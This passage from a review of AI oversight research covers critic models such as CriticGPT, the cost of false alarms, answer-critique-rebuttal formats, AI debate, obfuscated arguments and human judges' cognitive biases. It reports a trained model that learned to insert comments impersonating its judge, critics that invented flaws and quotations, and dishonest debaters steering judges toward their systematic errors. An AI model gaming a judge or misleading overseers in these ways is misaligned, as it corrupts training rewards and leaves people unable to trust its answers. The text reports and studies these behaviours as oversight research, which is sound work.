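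The critiques also made people harsher about summaries that the model had written normally. People reported a flaw in 78% of these summaries when they saw critiques and 54% when they didn't, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticism may have been unfair, because the model had to produce a critique even if the summary was perfect, and the researchers checked the validity of criticisms only for the misleading summaries.

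### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the edited code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should catch. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training CriticGPT.

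The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

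The result for ChatGPT's own bugs is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but OpenAI's announcement gives that figure as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

CriticGPT's critiques included invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. When contractors edited a draft by CriticGPT, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's did.

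In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The difference between these figures doesn't measure how much a critique helps a reader, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out as flawed.

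Neither study measured how often critiques led people to reject correct work. All the programs in the main CriticGPT tests had known bugs, and all the misleading summaries had known flaws.

### What false alarms cost

Precision is the share of a critic's comments that identify real flaws, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds. The following example, whose numbers are all invented, compares a cautious critic with an exhaustive one. An AI gives 100 answers, 20 of which have one flaw each. Each comment concerns a different answer and takes the reader five minutes to check. The reader accepts every answer unless a comment persuades them otherwise. They believe every comment that identifies a real flaw and a quarter of the false alarms.

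| | Cautious critic | Exhaustive critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 12 | 18 |
| False alarms | 3 | 42 |
| Precision | 80% | 30% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Time spent checking | 1 hour 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| Correct answers rejected | 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Reader's accuracy | 91% | 88% |

Without a critic, the reader would accept all 100 answers and be right about 80 of them. Both critics improve on that, but the exhaustive one takes four times as long as the cautious one and leaves the reader slightly less accurate.

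The comparison changes if the AI improves and only 5 of its 100 answers are flawed. If each critic flags the same proportions of flawed and correct answers as before, the exhaustive critic's precision falls to 8%. The reader's accuracy with that critic is 87%, lower than the 95% from accepting every answer. With the cautious critic, it is 97%.

CriticGPT's designers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each comment, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also contained more false claims.

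CriticGPT's successor at OpenAI puts precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run programs. They argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In their view, a comment is worth showing if this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

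Suppose a real finding saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The exhaustive critic's average comment then saves 0.3 × 60 − 5 − 0.7 × 10 = 6 minutes. But if its 60 comments include the cautious critic's 15, the other 45 contain only 6 real flaws, and checking them produces an average net loss of almost 6 minutes per comment. A designer should therefore consider how much time each additional comment saves rather than the average across all comments.

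Trębacz and colleagues add that a critic used only to train other models can be more sensitive, since its false alarms don't take up anyone's time.

### Invented flaws and second checkers

Newer critics still invent flaws, and these can sound expert. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17 circles. A critic objected that some of the circles must coincide and cited the nine-point circle, a real result about triangles. The answering model accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. The example was chosen for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

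*Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025) gives a rough idea of how critiques can fail. One of the researchers examined 25 critiques and found that six were too generic to help, five had reasoning that seemed sound until read closely, and five contained factual errors.

One remedy is to have a second model check the critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to find problems in mathematical proofs and score each proof. A critic could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the problems, so they trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the critic's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the proof scores remained equally accurate. However, the model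 that measured this improvement was the same one whose rating had been part of the reward.

A second checker can remove real findings along with false alarms. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), using more AI reviewers caught more of the important bugs but raised more false alarms. Adding a model to validate the reviewers' comments reduced the false alarms, but it could also remove comments about real bugs.

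Deciding what counts as a false alarm can be difficult. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on software fixes that looked right but were wrong. Most of the models' false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shared, so a developer might still have wanted to know about some of them. In 163 reviews, the models approved a fix even though the review included a specific concern about how the code worked. A person would have had to read the review, not just the verdict, to know about the concern and investigate it.

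### Whether critiques improve readers' decisions

The evidence from human readers is less encouraging than the evidence on how many flaws critics find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The AI review drew their attention to the parts of the code it mentioned, so they may have overlooked other parts. It did little to help them find serious problems. It also saved no time, because they had to check its comments.

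Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 university graduates answer difficult exam questions with three levels of AI help, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. At the first level, people saw two AI answers. At the second, they also saw two AI critiques, each of which compared the answers and chose one. At the third, they also saw AI critiques of those critiques.

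| Questions and AI model | No AI | Two answers | Answers and critiques | Critiques of critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Maths, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The critiques added 2 to 8 percentage points, and further critiques lowered accuracy slightly. Each percentage seems to be based on about 64 responses, so all the changes that followed the critiques could be due to chance.

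Each of these critiques included a choice of answer, so none was purely a list of flaws. The opposing cases that Palod and colleagues tested were closer to that, but readers always saw them alongside a case for the answer. It would be useful to repeat that experiment with a critic that is allowed to report finding no flaws, because such a report would give readers a reason to keep a correct answer.

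### Answer, critique and rebuttal

In the answer-critique-rebuttal format, one model answers a question, another criticises the answer, the first may reply, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The first model argues for an answer it produced itself, unlike in debates over two assigned answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this format with weaker models judging stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They compared this format with open consultancy, in which the answering model defended its own answer and there was no critic.

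They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for identifying right answers with the F1 for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
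| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This avoids the trade-off found in most of the experiments with people.

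In these three pairings, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that included an independent check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish which of these conditions matters more.

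Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Judges who also saw a second round of arguments gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests displaying the answer with one critique and leaving out the longer exchange.

The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would make the same gains. A strong critic will often be better than a lay reader at recognising errors, but the reader may be unable or unwilling to check the critic's claims. Someone who can't run a program has to accept much of what the critic says without checking it, as gpt-oss-20B mostly did.

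### Training a model against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used critiques to train the answering model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one form of reward hacking, the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its scores rise while its answers get worse.

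Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and critiques of those solutions. A fixed judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solution's author received the share of votes in its favour as a reward, and the critic received the rest.

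Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

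Training did not make the critiques good to read. Early in training, they often acknowledged that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, even when the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions. The critiques identified some real gaps in reasoning but also objected to the wording of the problems. When the researchers used a deliberately weakened judge, the critiques included invented quotations and claims that the solver had misread the question.

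In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words, which prevented the problem but left less room to explain subtle errors.

A rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, but it made the solutions more accurate with the weakened judge. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment ran an experiment that selected the best of many answers instead of training a model. Rebuttals helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. The group also noticed that critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious of them.

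The training study measures whether critiques lead a model to produce better answers, which a user would normally see without the critiques. It doesn't show that people judge answers better when they read critiques. But it suggests that a critic trained only to win can end up misleading readers, since an invented quotation may fool a person as easily as it fooled the weakened judge.

### Critics with the same blind spots

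A critic can miss an error for the same reason that the answering model made it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), an early version of a model that judged its own answers marked 4% of them as wrong when 27% were. Even if every answer it marked was wrong, so were at least 23 of every 96 it didn't mark (24%). A reader would therefore have learned almost nothing from a lack of criticism. Further training made the model better at recognising its errors. Shao and colleagues saw the same leniency when their model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, although a separate critic easily found the flaws.

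A critic may also detect a flaw but fail to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear evidence that the gap between these abilities was smaller in larger models. A display that shows only written critiques can therefore leave out a doubt that the model would have expressed if asked whether the answer was flawed.

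The OpenAI code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe uses the same underlying model as the system that writes the code. To check whether the reviewer was lenient on AI-written code, they measured how often authors changed their code after a comment. The rate was 46% for comments on AI-written code and 53% for those on human-written code. They take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's output. But an error that the reviewer missed produces no comment, so a shared blind spot would not show up in these figures.

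A new critic that has not followed the earlier work can help catch flaws. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic that had followed the work on one problem accepted draft solutions seven times. A new critic rejected all of them, and human referees judged the final solution incomplete.

Using a different model may also help, but different models can miss the same flaw. A ProofCouncil critic accepted a solution to another problem even though the solution relied on a technical claim that its references did not prove. When the researchers gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions, whereas the human referees rejected the solution.

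## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

A static two-sided display is a debate that stops after one turn, so the reader decides without seeing how either side would answer the other. In the display about Joe Torre's rank, a second turn would have let the side arguing for fifth place list the four managers with more wins. The other side would then have had to dispute a name on the list or drop the point.

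Longer formats may also let the judge ask questions between turns, such as where the ranking came from. They may let the debaters quote from a source, with a program marking each quotation that matches the source word for word.

Extra turns take time to read. They also help both sides, because the dishonest side gets as many chances to explain away its errors as the honest side gets to expose them. Debate favours the truth only if the honest side makes better use of the extra turns.

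### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. They assumed that sustaining a lie is harder than refuting one, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

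The rules build on this assumption. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. The paragraph against the Neptune claim would lose just for treating 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. A debater can also lose because of an honest mistake. GPT-5 could have lost a debate in which its answer was right because it gave the wrong height for a scaled-down Mount Everest.

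In the original proposal, both debaters choose which answer to argue for, and they may choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer. They therefore test how well judges resist a committed advocate for that answer, and provide less evidence about whether AI systems free to choose would settle on the truth.

The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time and a written proof from one AI system can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger. PSPACE covers problems that need only a moderate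 amount of memory but may take enormously long to solve, such as whether one player can force a win in certain board games.

Debate aims to reduce a huge argument to one short path that a person can check, and a board game shows how this could work. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, too many for any judge to examine. But if one debater claims that White can force a win within ten moves, that debater can play White while the opponent plays Black. If both always choose the best move, this single game shows whether the claim is true, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

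Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The debaters could not fake a pixel, but language models can invent facts, which is why many later experiments check quotations.

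### Obfuscated arguments

Outside board games, the debaters have to build the tree of possible arguments themselves. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree in mind and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable searcher ends at a leaf without a flaw, the judge can be confident in the whole tree.

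This reasoning fails if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. Fast tests can show that it isn't, without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But working out which one means finding a factor, and for a large enough number that can take far longer than the test. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten. If the dishonest debater splits each range into ten, and each part into ten again, guessing would succeed about one time in a thousand.

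In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a debater turns an easy question into subquestions so hard that the opponent can't locate the error despite knowing that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) reports that this happened in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already noted that people who are losing at Go sometimes complicate the game on purpose, since a more random outcome can only help them. They expected AI debaters to do the same.

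The PSPACE result avoids the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the factor. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls the problem a serious obstacle in practice, because finding the flawed subquestion may take far more computation than creating it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the honest debater's task by having a prover break the claim into subclaims and an estimator state how likely each one is to be true. The prover, not the opponent, then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't reliably find an estimate worth disputing. If the judge treats the estimates as independent, the chance that all ten statements are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The argument therefore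 no longer establishes that the number is prime, even though the estimator hasn't had to find the factor.

The protocol makes it harder to win with some honest arguments. If a sound argument has 100 necessary steps and an estimator gives each a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument gets only a 37% chance, although no single estimate is far enough off to be worth disputing. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates.

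One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and follow the majority. If five sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, but this falls to 80% if all five copied one article. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines this weakness, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had listed as an open problem. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent.

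*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers another remedy, in which the challenger samples the subclaims on which the conclusion depends most. The challenger needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. The paper also proves that if a protocol can use human judgement only by asking people questions, this kind of debate is efficient only when the conclusion isn't too sensitive to changes in the answers to the subquestions.

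### Human judges and hidden stories

Early experiments with people used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Only the debaters knew the text, so the judge was like a lay person supervising an expert.

Parrish and colleagues ran two of these experiments in 2022. In the first, people who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges saw both. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, but passages that people had picked out from the text did. The second experiment added a round of counter-arguments, and judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

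Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Skilled human debaters argued for opposing answers and supported them with verified quotations from a story the judge could not read. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single expert argued to other judges for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

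The researchers attributed 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts to the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debate removes most of that difficulty, because the opponent has read the same story and has an incentive to quote the missing passage. The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. These percentages seem to rest on only about two dozen mistakes in each format.

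In a quarter of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, having read little more than a static display. This suggests that later rounds help, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had compared how often judges stopped that early when they were right. In 8% of the mistakes, probably two debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent exposed it. In practice, then, the one-flaw rule can also lead a judge to reject a true answer.

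Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Two models that could read a science-fiction story argued over two possible answers for several rounds, writing their turns simultaneously. The judges, who were people or weaker models, could not read the story but saw verified quotations from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76% with the debates, compared with 60% and 48% without the debates or the story.

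To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model such as GPT-4 Turbo write up to 16 versions of each argument and chose the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. With a lone consultant, Recchia and colleagues report, accuracy fell as the consultant got stronger, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, including when they were wrong. This is the most encouraging result for debate as an oversight method, since AI systems will probably become more persuasive, and it suggests that having an opponent can make that persuasiveness help the judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael also describes the human judges as reasonably calibrated, whereas readers of the static displays by Si and colleagues stayed too confident in their mistakes.

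The extra turns may not explain why the results of Khan and colleagues differ from those of Parrish and colleagues, because the later experiments also differed in their debaters, their quotations and their judges' access to the text. Some evidence suggests that the extra turns made little difference. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect, which agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. Elasky and colleagues also report that rebuttals added almost nothing for their model judges.

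Comparing debate with two independent arguments, one for each answer, would give the best evidence on whether rebuttal helps. Arnesen and colleagues included this comparison, which they call double consultancy, when they trained models to debate. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest baseline in that study. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant may therefore come from seeing arguments for both answers, which a static display also provides.

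### What hiding the text does

The judge can learn what the hidden story contains only from the debaters, so each genuine quotation is new information. Debaters would often lack this advantage in other settings. Two debaters with opposed interests search the story for the passages that matter most, which makes the debate partly a search tool. The human-picked passages that helped judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues served the same purpose, as did the selected web quotes that helped raters in the study by Jain and colleagues.

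In many other oversight problems, the judge seems to have the evidence but lack the skill to evaluate it. For example, a user who asks for a computer program can see the whole program but can't tell whether it works. Debate won't help in these cases if it only finds evidence. Debaters would have to explain the evidence in a way that lets the judge check it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with weaker models as judges, using mathematics, programming, logic and image questions as well as stories. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with asking the judge model the question directly, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the story, but results on the other tasks were mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*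 (2025), a Google DeepMind report, summarizes the study as finding that debate did not significantly beat direct answers when no information was hidden from the judge.

Results from model judges may not predict how well debate helps human judges. A language model judging a mathematics problem can often work out the answer itself, and a debate may only distract it. When Carro and colleagues ran debates about unfamiliar technologies with no information hidden, human judges improved but most of the model judges did not. The gap in ability between judge and debater may also be too wide for debate to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an earlier argument by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

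Elasky and colleagues also hid no information from the judge. Their critics helped only when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and being better at solving the problems was not enough. In one Qwen pairing, the critic solved 73.7% of the programming problems alone and the judge solved 65.2%. With the critic's help, the judge's macro-F1 rose by 14.0 points. In another pairing the gap was wider, 65.2% against 52.0%, but the judge's macro-F1 did not improve.

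In the successful pairings, seeing the critique brought judges to within 3 points of the critic's own score, but not clearly above it. Someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume the critic is trustworthy, and the experiment did not include a critic that tried to mislead.

### Consultancy as a baseline

Comparisons with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, make debate look better than it might be in use. When the consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, the same as guessing. A more persuasive consultant brings the judge's score closer to 50%. In practice, an AI system would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right.

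In an invented example, a judge who hears an unpersuasive consultant accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Another judge, who hears a persuasive consultant, accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates is 10 percentage points instead of 30.

| Consultant | Judge's accuracy, answer assigned and wrong half the time | Judge's accuracy, AI chooses and is right 90% of the time |
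|---|---|---|
| Unpersuasive | 65% | 77% |
| Persuasive | 55% | 87% |

Persuasiveness lowers the judge's accuracy by 10 points when the experimenter assigns the consultants' answers (middle column) and raises it by 10 when they choose their own (last column). A debate format that gave 80% accuracy would beat both consultants in the first case but lose to the persuasive one in the second.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed it in 2024 as a training method. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a model picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator rates how likely that side is to be right, and the model's reward depends on that rating. Roger considers the training essential to a strong baseline because it makes the consultant as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer in their 2024 study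 but did not train it this way. They also tested open debate, where one model chooses an answer and another argues against it. Judges accepted wrong choices less often in open debate than in open consultancy.

Recchia and colleagues also used an untrained version, and they think both studies show that even this weaker form is hard to beat reliably. The 14-point gain that Elasky and colleagues found is more convincing because it was over open consultancy rather than over a consultant forced to be wrong half the time.

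Open consultancy works well only as long as the AI tries to be right. If the persuasive consultant in the example deliberately chose wrong answers on a few important questions, the judge would accept 85% of them, and the 87% average would conceal this. This is another reason to report results for right and wrong answers separately. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) goes further and proposes judging each protocol by how much better an AI system scores under it for telling the truth than for deceiving. This measure is closer to what matters when developers use verdicts as training rewards, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026.

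### Judges who make the same mistake every time

The theory assumes that the judge is reliable on the simple claims where a debate ends, but people aren't, and their errors may be systematic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. The institute's follow-up, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that argument.

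Patterns in the judge's errors matter because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. Suppose an argument breaks down into 1,000 simple claims and the judge is right about 950 of them. The judge is 95% accurate on a random claim, but a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer the debate towards one of the other 50 and win.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If five people with independent errors replaced the judge in the example, a majority would be wrong about only one of the 1,000 claims. If all five shared the same misconceptions, the majority would still be wrong about 50, and adding more jurors like them would not help. Voudouris and colleagues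 therefore want tests of the worst claims a debater could reach, whereas experiments usually report an average.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could exploit human judges' cognitive biases. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. Two language models accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, in three turns each. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or arranging them to anchor the judge on an early impression. The facts stayed almost the same, and the researchers applied each technique to the side accusing the guilty suspect in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent one in others.

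The four techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Individual estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But a model trained against human judges could discover more persuasive techniques.

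The opposing side's replies did not protect judges in this experiment. However, those replies were written for the original debate, so they never pointed out the jargon or the fallacies. Pointing them out might have helped, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order, so the two in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier. The midpoint of the two figures is 52%, little better than guessing between two suspects. The stories were hard because the innocent suspect was the one readers most often suspected. Among participants who explained their verdicts,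 those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

### Replacing persuasion with checks

An alternative is to let the AI argue but give weight only to the parts of its argument that the person can test. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) develops this idea for one AI and one human verifier, as in consultancy. The verifier asks for details and checks them, and each passed check adds evidence for the claim. The verifier rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

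A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The verifier can multiply both the original tables and the AI's answer by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five such checks.

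The theory allows for human error. If the verifier gets 2% of the checks wrong, a wrong answer could pass five checks 3.8% of the time (0.52⁵), and a right one would pass them all about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With ten checks, the figures fall to 0.1% and 82%. Adding checks therefore rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones, a trade-off that also appears in most experiments with opposing cases.

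The guarantee needs no second AI, and eloquence can't weaken it. But few questions in this field come with such a check. Nobody knows the chance that a follow-up question about Joe Torre or a detective story will expose a lie, and the guarantee can't be calculated without that figure. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with language models in both roles, and whether accepted answers were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the pair of models. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

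## Prior beliefs and confirmation bias

People who judge a debate about a story they have never read start with no opinion on it, but they already have opinions on many other questions. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, may then affect how they read the two cases. Someone who believes a false claim might accept the case for it, find fault with the case against it, and end up more certain than before, in which case presenting both sides would do harm.

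The classic evidence for this worry is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which reports an experiment on 24 Stanford undergraduates who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. For each study, students first saw only the result and said how far it had changed their views. They then read the study's details, some criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms, rated the study, and again said how far their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

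Both groups thought the study supporting their own side was better, a pattern called biased assimilation. The table shows the average ratings of how well each study was done, along with those from an exact replication in 2014.

| Study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
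| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

After reading both studies, the supporters in 1979 reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and the opponents 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two groups' views further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarisation.

The timing of the shift matters for displays that include critiques. After seeing only a result, both groups of students in 1979 reported moving in its direction, even if it was unwelcome. Supporters turned against the unwelcome study only after reading the details and criticisms, which may have given them reasons to dismiss it. But in 2014, people resisted unwelcome results from the start, so this explanation is uncertain.

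### Do attitudes really polarise?

Later studies confirmed biased assimilation but cast doubt on polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarisation in how people said their views on capital punishment had changed. Reported change is a weak measure, because people asked how far a study moved them may instead say how strongly they feel. According to the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after people saw the evidence.

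The original experiment also had no control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so nobody knows what they would have said after reading something else. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed this by randomly giving 686 people different pairs of reports on the death penalty. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, found that it increased crime, or was inconclusive. The 118 people who read one report on each side formed the 2014 replication.

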